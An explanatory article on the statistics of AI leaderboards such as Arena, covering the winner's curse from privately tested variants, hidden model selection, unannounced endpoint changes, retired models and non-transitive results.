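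The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, an ordinary result for two equal models. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors. This suggests a real difference, but a single pair is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what the two versions obtained, so the gap may also be larger than a typical one.

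### Arena's reply

Arena responded that private testing had been part of its published policy since March 2024 and was open to every developer, as capacity allowed. It argued that large companies test more models because they develop more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, counting models that handle images, or two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

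Arena pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the difference between their scores was within the expected noise. This is correct. It is also compatible with the paper's argument, because a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise.

The main dispute was about the size of the effect. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. The current version of the paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, but its result still depends on how different the variants are. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real votes, and found that the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points.

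That figure is close to the 14 points in the table of equal variants, which would be somewhat lower if the table included ties, because ties reduce the noise in a score. Arena's simulation therefore supports the standard theory of the winner's curse. Arena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points is more than twice Carbon's five-point lead over Argon on 18 November 2026, so an effect of that size could easily change which model is announced as the winner. The effect would also be larger at the current minimum of 1,000 votes than at the 3,000 Arena assumed.

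### Separating luck from a better model

*Feedback on Figure 7* also objects that the paper's simulation mixes the effect of luck with that of real differences in quality. If the variants differ in quality, the top scorer is probably one of the better ones, and choosing it produces a better model. Arena considers this part of a benchmark's purpose. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing."

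The two effects are easy to separate if both the true scores and the errors follow bell curves. Let t be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and s the standard error of each measured score. The best of 27 measured scores is then, on average, 2.0 × √(t² + s²) above the variants' average. The part of this due to luck is

inflation = luck share × total gain, where luck share = s² / (t² + s²)

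The rest is a real improvement over the average variant. The table shows the result for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Total gain | Real improvement | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 points | 13 points |
| 5 points | 16 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 points | 7 points |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |

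The more the variants differ in ability, the larger the total gain and the smaller the inflation, which is how the two simulations could give such different results. Arena's variants were identical, so the entire 11-point gain was luck. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that their measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, about 47 of the 50 points would be real improvement and 3 would be inflation.

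Even when testing several variants yields a better model, it can make the comparison between companies unfair. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average than the other. The weaker family came out ahead when its developer could test several variants and the other developer submitted only one. The leaderboard might then rank the released models correctly but be a poor guide to which company built better models, because the developer that submitted only one may have had a stronger variant that it never tested.

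The improvement in winning votes on that board may also not carry over to other uses. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was customised to suit human preferences. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena then added the openly available version as a separate entry. Any advantage that the customised version had would recur with new votes, so it was not luck, but people who downloaded the open version would not have received it.

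### What fresh votes can fix

Arena also argued that the inflation soon disappears because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. The earlier selection doesn't bias these new votes, but how fast the inflation falls depends on whether Arena combines them with the old votes.

Suppose the best of 27 equally capable variants had 3,000 votes when its developer chose it, and its score was 13 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes, the excess falls to three fifths, or about 8 points. After 27,000 fresh votes, it is about 1 point. If Arena instead counts only fresh votes, the inflation from private testing disappears immediately, though the margin of error is wider at first. The model in first place on a given day will still tend to have had good luck in its recent votes, because the leaderboard ranks models by score.

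In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. According to the LMArena changelog, the rule Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 applies a "preliminary" label to any model that was tested anonymously and then released, however many variants the developer tried. The label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the rule sets no specific number.

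Arena's current policy keeps this rule but doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count once the label comes off. Arena can exclude earlier votes. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to make two larger changes, to set a public limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time) and to publish every variant's score permanently. Arena has done neither. Its policy lets developers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints" and withdraw unreleased models. Arena sends results for unreleased models privately to the developer and posts only released models' scores on the board. Readers therefore know that a preliminary score may belong to a variant the developer selected, but not how many variants the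 developer chose from.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders can't calculate the right correction because they don't know how many variants a developer tested. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead examines how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being good evidence that any of them was better than a given rival.

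The calculation is simplest if the variants' results are independent. Let p be the chance that a single variant, no better than the rival, would show a lead at least as large as the published one. With k such variants, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The lead counts as significant if its p-value, corrected for the number of hidden variants, is at most 5%. For example, the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led the next by 2.61 standard errors, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0045. That lead would remain significant with 11 hidden variants but not with 12.

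Test scores for variants of one model are rarely independent, because the variants come from the same base model and attempt the same questions, so they tend to succeed and fail together. If 27 variants gave identical answers, they would get identical scores, and choosing the highest would add no inflation. For equally capable variants, the average inflation is what it would be if their scores were independent, multiplied by √(1 − correlation). With 27 variants and a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, it falls from 2.0 standard errors to 0.6.

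Yang and Chen calculated how large a lead must be to remain convincing after accounting for 27 variants, at different levels of correlation. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival.

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Number of independent tries with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
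| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 1 (identical results) | 1.64 | 1 |

The calculation uses the lowest correlation because an average could hide one unusual variant among many near-copies. That variant would give the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

### Which correlation to use

The relevant correlation is between the scores that determine the ranking, which can differ greatly from how often two models agree on individual questions. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. With all the questions pooled, the correlation between variants was about 0.90. But leaderboards of this kind average the two test results with equal weight, and chance affects the shorter test's result more. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance in the combined score,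 and the variants agreed much less on it. The correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46.

With 27 equal variants, a correlation of 0.90 would imply that the top score is inflated by about 0.6 standard errors, and a correlation of 0.46 would imply about 1.5. The estimate also depends on what we imagine redrawing when the test is repeated. When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation between combined scores rose to 0.92.

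### Most gaps fail before any correction

Yang and Chen examined all 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming its developer had done no private testing. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

That result reflects crowding more than private testing. Neighbours on a board of 395 models are bound to have close scores, and few developers would announce a lead over a mid-ranked model. Hidden variants matter only for the few leads large enough to look convincing, which here means the top three.

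- The first-placed model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would survive 17 hidden variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. A stricter calculation, which allows for the effect of selection on the estimated standard error and correlation with the rival, reduces this to 8. To survive 27 variants under the stricter calculation, every pair would need a correlation of at least 0.85. The highest minimum that Yang and Chen found in 12 families of related public models was 0.79.
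- The second-placed model's lead of 3.26 standard errors would survive 27 variants whatever their correlation.
- The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would no longer be significant with three hidden variants.

These are limits on what the published leads can support. They don't show that any of the developers tested variants in private.

### Hidden variants on Arena

Private testing is more of a problem on Arena because two variants of a model are scored in separate battles with different prompts. Their chance errors are therefore nearly independent even if the models are identical, as the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B showed, so each hidden variant gives the developer almost a full extra try at a high score. Yang and Chen fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 135,632 public Arena battles among 52 models. For five pairs of models from the same developer, the correlation between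 the errors in their scores was between −0.05 and −0.02, which is consistent with zero.

In that data, most gaps between adjacent models near the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors, too small to be significant. The leader was 2.47 standard errors ahead of the second model, which came from the same developer. That lead is significant on its own, but would not be after correcting for 27 hidden variants. One other gap, of 3.9 standard errors, would still be significant after that correction. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but it led the next model by only about one standard error.

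The independent formula also applies to the November 2026 board without ties. The leader's 3-point lead over the second entry was not significant even without hidden variants. Its 17-point lead over the third entry was 2.2 standard errors and would remain significant with three hidden variants. Its 24-point lead over the fourth was 3.1 standard errors and would remain significant with about 49. These figures assume that all of the leader's votes came from the private test. Any votes cast after the developer chose the model would make its leads more robust.

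Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and publish the resulting limits. They also ask for a record of when the developer fixed the set of candidates, because their method assumes this happened before the developer saw any results. The formula doesn't cover a developer who uses the scores of the first ten variants to design the next ten. As an alternative, they suggest choosing the model on one set of data and scoring it on another.

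## When the population of models keeps changing

The methods for separating luck from skill suit a sports league because the same teams play all season, each stays at roughly the same strength, and analysts can often treat those strengths as draws from a bell curve. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to enter and when, list several settings of one model side by side, and sometimes alter a model without changing its name.

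### What one old model does to the luck share

Suppose a leaderboard has five entries with scores of 1,500, 1,480, 1,460, 1,440 and 1,420, each with a standard error of 3 points. The luck variance is 3², or 9, and the variance of the scores is 1,000, so the luck share is 0.9%. The site then adds an old model with 1,100 points and the same standard error. The variance of the scores rises to 22,400, and the luck share falls to 0.04%.

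The order of the original five is no more certain than before. Neighbours are still 20 points apart, and the standard error of each gap is still 4.2 points. The luck share fell because it depends on the spread of the whole group, and most of that spread is now the distance between the old model and the rest. If the site retired the old model, the luck share would rise more than twentyfold without any score becoming less reliable.

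Near-copies of existing entries also change the luck share. They raise it if they sit in the middle of the group and have less effect near the top:

| Group | Average score | Variance of scores | Luck share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five entries | 1,460 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With an old model at 1,100 | 1,400 | 22,400 | 0.04% |
| With five near-copies at 1,460 | 1,460 | 444 | 2.0% |
| With five near-copies at 1,500 | 1,480 | 889 | 1.0% |

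In SWE-Duel, a tournament in which coding agents hide bugs for each other, Gemini 3.1 Pro joined after the other ten competitors had finished and came last. Minn and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model with and without Gemini's five matches, and the order of the other ten was the same. But including Gemini raises the variance of the published strengths by a third, from 5.3 to 7.0.

### Several settings of one model

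Arena often lists the same model more than once. On 27 July 2026, for example, it added Claude Opus 5 to its text board at both high and maximum reasoning effort. Because both entries use the same model, their underlying skills are related, but the chance errors in their scores are nearly independent because each entry has its own battles.

Calculations that treat entries as separate draws from a population understate the uncertainty when several entries are almost the same model. The first 20 entries on the November board without ties had a luck share of 6.4%. If they were 20 independent draws from a bell curve, the 95% interval for that share would be about 3% to 11%. If they were really five models, each at four almost identical settings, there would be only five independent draws, and the interval would be about 1% to 18%.

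Listing a model under several settings also gives its developer more chances at first place. Suppose one company lists four equally good settings of its model, and a rival lists a single entry that is just as good. If all five entries get the same number of votes, at least one of the company's four will rank above the rival's 80% of the time. The best of the four scores will also be about one standard error too high on average. Private variants have the same effect, but here readers can see how many entries the company has.

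### Why a bell curve fits poorly

The Bayesian method of Gilbert and Wells assumes that skill follows a bell curve across the population, but Arena's scores do not. On the November board without ties, the scores had a standard deviation of 182 points. In a bell curve with that spread, the top 51 of 421 entries would typically span about 330 points. On the board they spanned only 72, from 1,550 to 1,478. Developers keep entering models close to the current best, while the old models form a long tail below.

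A poorly chosen population distorts the correction for luck. Suppose a newcomer joins the five-entry leaderboard with a score of 1,500 and a standard error of 20 points, because it has few votes. If the population is the five entries, shrinkage moves the newcomer 29% of the way back to their average, to about 1,488. If the population also includes the 1,100-point model, shrinkage moves it only 2% of the way to the new average, to about 1,498. Including this obsolete model removes most of the correction, even though its score is almost no evidence of how good a new model is likely to be.

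Near-copies of a model can also shift the population average, and with it a newcomer's corrected score. Five copies of the 1,500-point entry would bring the average up to 1,480 and the newcomer's corrected score to about 1,494. An analyst could avoid this with a hierarchical statistical model that has one level for differences between models and another for differences between settings of the same model. The analyst would still have to decide how far back the population should go.

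### Models that stop playing

Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025 Arena had in effect retired 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models retired without notice, 64% had open weights or were fully open source. The rule at the time allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered something better at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that terms such as "same series" were undefined, so outsiders could not check how Arena applied the rule.

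A retired model keeps the score it earned on the prompts it faced before it retired. To test how this affects rankings, Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, on two types of task. Most of the first 1,000 battles used one type, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first type but 20% on the second. When D retired halfway through, B and C ranked higher than they did when all four models stayed in, and A and D ranked lower.

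The simulation shows that retirement can reorder the models that remain, but not how often this happens on Arena, because few real models would swing from 90% to 20%. The ranking without retirement averages over the old and new tasks, so a visitor who cares only about current prompts might prefer a third ranking based on the second half alone.

Retirement can also weaken the chain of shared opponents that links old models to new ones. The standard Bradley–Terry fit has a unique solution only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues restricted which of seven models could be compared directly, and the resulting ranking put the lower four in the wrong order. They say the chain could break completely on Arena. Arena reduces this risk by still counting battles against retired models towards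 current models' scores. It explained in August 2025 that these battles carry information about strength, which is true as long as voters still favour the same qualities in answers.

### One name, several systems

A model's name can refer to several different systems, partly because leaderboards on the same site can run it at different levels of reasoning effort. According to Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 joined the web development board at maximum effort on 23 September 2026, the text board at high effort two days later, and the search board at medium effort in October. Comparing its ranks on the three boards therefore means comparing three different configurations.

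Agent software, the program that lets a model run commands and edit files, also makes a difference. In July 2026 Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to its coding board at extra-high effort with OpenAI's Codex software, labelled "codex-harness". Three weeks later it added the same model at the same effort without that label. Both entries belong on the board because developers choosing a tool need to know about the combination, but they test the same weights.

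In SWE-Duel, Claude Opus 4.8 came second with a simple program called mini-swe-agent and eighth of 11 with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Its strengths with the two programs differ by 3.87, or about 670 points on Arena's scale. GPT-5.5 moved much less, finishing first with Codex and third with mini-swe-agent.

With ten matches each, the gap between the two Claude entries is only about two standard errors, so the software may not explain all of it. Nearly all of the gap comes from how often opponents failed to repair each entry's bugs, 27.3% of the time against 7.3%. The two entries were almost equally good at repairing other agents' bugs, with success rates of 88.7% and 87.3%. Each entry created its 15 tasks once and reused them in every match, so a few unusually hard bugs would have helped in all ten. When Minn and colleagues gave both sets of tasks to the same mid-ranked agent, it failed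 on 4 of 15 tasks in one set and 1 of 15 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score, and Arena has handled this in different ways. In September 2025 it listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 hosted by fal.ai separately from the version hosted by ByteDance, the model's developer. In August 2026 it kept the names of two Cosmos3 image entries but changed their scores to reflect the models' native endpoints (the online addresses where customers' software sends requests) instead of fal.ai.

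### The votes that Arena dropped for Claude Fable 5

Arena dropped the votes cast for Claude Fable 5 before 1 July 2026 from its coding, image, document and search boards. It did not explain why, but events at Anthropic suggest a reason.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The restored service had a stricter safety classifier, a program that screens requests, and sent blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as 9to5Google reported. Some requests had also gone to Opus 4.8 at launch, in under 5% of sessions according to Anthropic.

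The name "Claude Fable 5" therefore covered a mixture of two models, and the mixture changed on 1 July. Even a small share of substitutions can matter at the top of a leaderboard. If a model 100 points weaker answered in 5% of an entry's battles, the entry's score would fall by about 5 points, as much as Carbon's lead over Argon on 18 November.

The mixture changed again on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Arena's changelog for the following months lists no new cut-off date for the model's votes. Biology questions are probably a small part of what visitors ask, so the effect on the score may well be negligible.

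### How often models change without notice

Anthropic announced its changes, but many providers do not announce theirs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the provider has changed nothing, partly because servers process requests in batches and batch size slightly affects the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual range.

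They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an entry that collects votes for three months has about a 19% chance of changing at least once. The rate varied widely between providers:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
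| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's rate of zero is based on about seven endpoint-years of monitoring, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.4. When the researchers asked several providers about the changes, none confirmed a specific one, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate with a different method. The researchers searched for prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model alternates between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so that one token appears every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The study covered only cheap endpoints, so this rate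 may not apply to the expensive models at the top of a leaderboard.

One of the eight changes was drastic. The provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, and recorded this in its public changelog. Most changes were probably much smaller. Both methods are sensitive enough to detect a single step of additional training, and one change in the first study seems to have affected only how the provider converted tokens into text. Neither study measured how much the changes affected answer quality.

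The same problem affects tournaments run through such endpoints. Minn and colleagues accessed their nine models through a commercial gateway between 18 June and 30 August 2026. If the endpoints changed at the average rate in the first study, one or two of the nine would have changed during that period.

### How a change gets mistaken for luck

Suppose an entry's true score is 1,500 for its first 5,000 votes, then drops to 1,460 for the next 5,000 because the provider updates the model. Against opponents rated 1,480, it wins 52.9% of battles before the update and 47.1% after it. Its win rate over all 10,000 votes is 50%, so a single fit to them gives a score of 1,480 ± 7 points. That interval contains neither true score, and more votes in the same proportions would only narrow it.

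The fit gives each entry a single strength, so it can't represent the update and counts the extra wins in the first half and the extra losses in the second as random. Gilbert and Wells left beginners out of their board-game data to try to avoid the same error.

The effect on the luck share depends on the method. Suppose we compare the two halves of the votes for the five entries with standard errors of 3 points, as Getty and colleagues did with fantasy sports. Each half-score has a standard error of 4.2 points. If no model changes, the difference between an entry's two half-scores has a variance of 36. Dividing by 4 gives the luck variance of the full score, 9, and the luck share is 0.9% as before. Now suppose updates between the halves shift the true scores up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the difference rises to 136, which raises the estimated luck variance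 to 34 and the luck share to 3.4%, even though the voting is no noisier.

A luck share based on the published margins of error has the opposite problem. Those margins stay the same whether or not the model has changed, so they make the score look more precise than it is.

Providers change a model's weights all at once, often without giving a date, so leaving out an entry's early battles, as one might leave out beginners, would not solve the problem.

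### Fixed weights as an ideal competitor

In one respect, AI models suit this kind of statistics better than athletes do, because an open-weights model that a researcher has downloaded and runs with fixed settings doesn't get stronger or weaker between matches. Basketball teams change from week to week as players age, tire, get injured or learn from their last match.

Researchers can also repeat the contest, because an AI model, unlike a sports team, can attempt the same task as often as the budget allows. In SWE-Duel, each agent had to find and repair its own hidden bug once before the bug could enter the tournament. Minn and colleagues repeated this check three times on 44 of the bugs. The agents succeeded in all three attempts on 35 bugs, in two attempts on eight and in none on one. Overall, 91.7% of attempts succeeded, so about one in 12 failed on a task that the same agent had already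 solved. Repeating the check directly measures one source of luck, the variation between an agent's attempts at the same task, without any assumption about the population of agents.

This advantage applies to the weights file, but not necessarily to a service that offers the model. In the study of 189 endpoints, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Anyone could have downloaded the original weights, but the services' customers could not be sure they were still using them. Even unchanged weights can give slightly different results on a busy server, because it processes requests in batches of varying size. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal from Thinking Machines Lab for software whose results do not depend on batch size.

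An Arena score can drift even when the model's weights stay the same, because visitors' prompts and tastes change, and so do the site's rules. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats. A closed model can be rerun only while its developer keeps the old version available.

### Dates and change detectors

The simplest remedy is to put a date in each version's name and start a new entry when the model changes. Arena does this for some models, but not always in a way that keeps old tables clear. In March 2026 it added the date 7 February to the name of an older version of the image model Grok Imagine and gave the original, undated name to the latest version, so that name refers to different versions in older and newer tables.

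Dates help only if the site's operators know that something has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can update a model's weights, safety rules and servers without changing the endpoint's name. It proposes that companies test each update as they would a new version of any other software, and block it if it fails. A leaderboard could use a similar check to decide when to start a new entry.

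*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* puts the cost of running such a check every hour at about $0.52 per endpoint per year for the inexpensive models it covered. After a change, however, its method may need a new search for tied prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this search by sending the same fixed set of ordinary prompts to every endpoint, before and after any change. Detectors this sensitive would sometimes flag changes that no voter could notice, so a site would also need to test whether the answers had become better or worse.

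### How far back to count votes

A site can also limit the score to recent votes, as Arena did for Claude Fable 5. This removes the bias from the old version but increases sampling error because fewer votes remain. Whether the score becomes more accurate depends on how much the model changed.

Suppose an entry has 2,000 votes from before an update and 2,000 from after it. The new votes alone give a score with a standard error of 7.8 points. Using all 4,000 lowers the standard error to 5.5 points but moves the score by half the size of the change, d/2. The typical squared errors are

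new votes only: 7.8² = 60

all votes: 5.5² + (d/2)² = 30 + d²/4

The two are equal when d is about 11 points. If the update changed the true score by less than that, including the old votes gives a more accurate result. With 20,000 votes on each side, the break-even point is only 3.5 points. A strict cut-off therefore does little harm to the accuracy of a popular entry's score, but for an entry with few votes, keeping the old ones after a minor update may be more accurate. Nobody knows d in advance, and estimating it requires the same votes the site is deciding whether to use.

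### A fixed reference population

Even with dates or time windows, the luck share changes whenever someone adds an old model or another effort setting. To prevent this, the site needs a fixed list of competitors. Gilbert and Wells suggest that, with further assumptions, analysts could estimate luck for a "standard population" of players with a given distribution of experience. The equivalent for AI would be a published list of models at one setting each, preferably open-weight models that the site runs itself. Every new entry would play against the models on the list, and the site would calculate the luck share for the same list each time.

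Minn and colleagues tried two small versions of this idea. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted to repair bugs written by three successive versions of the model GLM. It failed on 1 of 12 bugs from the oldest version, 0 of 13 from the next and 6 of 14 from the newest. Because DeepSeek V4 Pro was the opponent each time, the increase in failures can't be due to weaker opposition, though the samples are small.

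In the other, GLM-5.2 attempted all 134 bugs from the main tournament. Kimi K2.7 Code's bugs had defeated 17.9% of its tournament opponents, but none of its 13 bugs defeated GLM-5.2. Minn and colleagues suggest that Kimi had benefited from a few weak opponents. That is possible, but with only 13 attempts, the 95% interval for Kimi's success rate against GLM-5.2 runs from 0% to 23%, which includes 17.9%. A score against a single reference model also depends on that model's particular weaknesses.

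A fixed list of reference models also goes out of date. A new model rated 400 points above a reference model will beat it 91% of the time, and each battle between them provides only a third as much information about the new model's strength as an even match would. At the pace of improvement on Arena since 2023, a reference model that starts among the leaders would fall 400 points behind in less than three years. The site would have to replace the reference models gradually, with old and new ones playing each other long enough to connect their scores.

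## When one skill number does not exist

Even if neither the list of models nor the models themselves change, one score per model may not describe the results. Suppose model A beats B in 70% of battles, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. No three scores can reproduce this, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Statisticians call this pattern non-transitivity.

Each of the three models wins 70% of its battles against one rival and 30% against the other, so each wins half overall. Knowing one model's name then gives no information about the result, and the entropy measure comes out at 100% luck. But someone who knows both names can pick the winner 70% of the time, which lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.88. About 0.12 bits of the apparent luck therefore depends on the pairing. A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't capture this either, because it gives the three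 models equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for each side in every battle, however many votes the site collects.

Prompts can hide structure in the same way. Suppose A wins 70% of battles on code, B wins 70% on verse, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Each model again wins half its battles, but this time even knowing both names doesn't help predict the winner. Knowing the kind of prompt as well removes the same 0.12 bits of uncertainty. If code then rises to 60% of prompts, A wins 54% of battles and leads by 28 Arena points, although neither model has changed. The arithmetic is the same for two groups of voters with opposite tastes.

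### Splitting results into a ranking and a cycle

A method from combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that studies flows on networks, separates the part of a set of results that fits one ranking from the part that runs in circles. Suppose A beats B 64.0% of the time, B beats C 64.0%, and A beats C 57.1%. The steps are:

1. Convert each win rate to a gap in Arena points. A leads B by 100, B leads C by 100, and A leads C by 50.
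2. Give each model the average of its gaps to all the models, counting a gap of zero to itself. A gets (0 + 100 + 50)/3, or 50 points. B gets 0 and C gets −50.
3. Subtract these scores from one another to get the gaps that a single ranking implies.
4. Treat whatever remains of each observed gap as the cyclic part.

| Pair | Observed gap | Part that fits a ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
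| A over B | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| B over C | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| C over A | −50 | −100 | 50 |

The ranking part always adds up to zero around a loop, so the total of the observed gaps (100 + 100 − 50 = 150) comes entirely from the cyclic part, which is 50 points for each of the three pairs. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the observed gaps, much as the variances of skill and luck add up. Here the total is 22,500, with 15,000 from the ranking and 7,500, or a third, from the cycle. In the 70% example, every gap is 147 points and entirely cyclic.

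The results in the table have a large cyclic part but no cycle, since A beats both rivals. Statisticians distinguish three levels of transitivity. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, the weak level requires that A win at least half its battles against C. The moderate level requires A's win rate against C to be at least the lower of the other two win rates, and the strong level requires it to be at least the higher. The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong level. The results in the table meet only the weak level, so they give the models a consistent order but can't give each one a score that predicts every matchup.

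Chance can also produce a cyclic part. Fang and colleagues point out that n models have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, but a Bradley–Terry fit describes them with only n − 1 numbers. The first 20 entries on the November board have 190 win rates, which the fit describes with 19 numbers, so most of the noise in the win rates ends up in the cyclic part. Even if there were no real cycles, with 100 votes per pair this method would attribute nearly 70% of the squared gaps among those 20 entries to cycles.

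### A Bayesian model that allows cycles

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, address this problem by estimating the ranking and the cycles together. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + cyclic effect for the pair + effect of known attributes

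The cyclic effects have a horseshoe prior, which pulls weak effects almost to zero and leaves strong ones nearly untouched, so the model can behave like an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit when the data contain no clear cycles. The model also gives the probability that the competitors have any consistent order.

In simulations with 10 competitors and 20 contests per pair, the 95% intervals from an ordinary Bayesian Bradley–Terry fit contained the true gap between two competitors only 36% of the time. Adding cyclic effects to the model raised this to 93%. For the ranking part alone, the ordinary fit's intervals contained the true value 92% of the time. Okahara and colleagues generated the data from the model with cyclic effects and made the cycles strong, which favours that model.

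They then applied the model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries in the 1930s. The ranking accounted for 57% of the squared gaps and cycles for 43%, and the estimated probability of a consistent order was essentially zero. Males generally dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. One female, for example, beat her mate, who beat a second male, who beat her. Sex and mating explained 82% of the ranking but only 34% of the cyclic part. For 503 encounters among nine guanacos, the estimated probability of a consistent order was 63%.

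Dominance between canary mates could reverse with the season. The statistical model assumes fixed effects, so it can't distinguish a permanent cycle from an order that changed over time. The same problem could arise on an AI leaderboard if a provider updated its model between battles with different opponents. The method would also be slow on a large leaderboard, because 421 entries have 87,990 independent cyclic effects. Its estimates for pairs that never met are extrapolations.

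### Looking for cycles in human votes

Few studies have tested human Arena votes for cycles, and they have found little evidence of them. The largest test, in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025), used about 1.5 million battles among 129 models. Adding information beyond one strength per model improved the fit by more than chance would (p = 0.001), so the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right for Arena. This result doesn't establish that cycles exist, because Bradley–Terry would also fail if strengths changed over time or if win rates followed a slightly different curve.

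Tang and colleagues also compared how well different rating systems predicted each next result. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.6931.

| Rating system | Arena | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, with one number per competitor | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| Elo2k, with several numbers per competitor | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| A separate win rate for each pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

The two richer systems, which can represent cycles, beat Elo on the card game Hearthstone but not on Arena, although both data sets averaged about 180 contests per pair. Any cycles in the Arena votes are therefore probably weaker or harder to learn than those in Hearthstone.

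Small cycles could still have gone unnoticed. If every pair's true gap differed by 10 points from the gap between the two scores, knowing those differences perfectly would improve the prediction score by only about 0.0004. A richer system would lose at least some of that gain because it has many more numbers to estimate. Yet 10 points is twice Carbon's lead over Argon on 18 November.

Two smaller analyses are consistent with this. In an early set of Arena conversations, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, but the observed win rates violated the stronger forms of transitivity. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations with 20 models. Its rankings mostly agreed with Arena's, but one method found a cycle among gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B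 and chatglm-6b. A single cycle is weak evidence, because three equally good models would appear to form one by chance a quarter of the time, and 20 models contain 1,140 groups of three.

### Cycles that come from the judge

Cycles are easier to find when an AI model is the judge, because it can compare all three pairs of answers to the same prompt. If its verdicts on three fixed texts form a cycle, the inconsistency must come from the judge.

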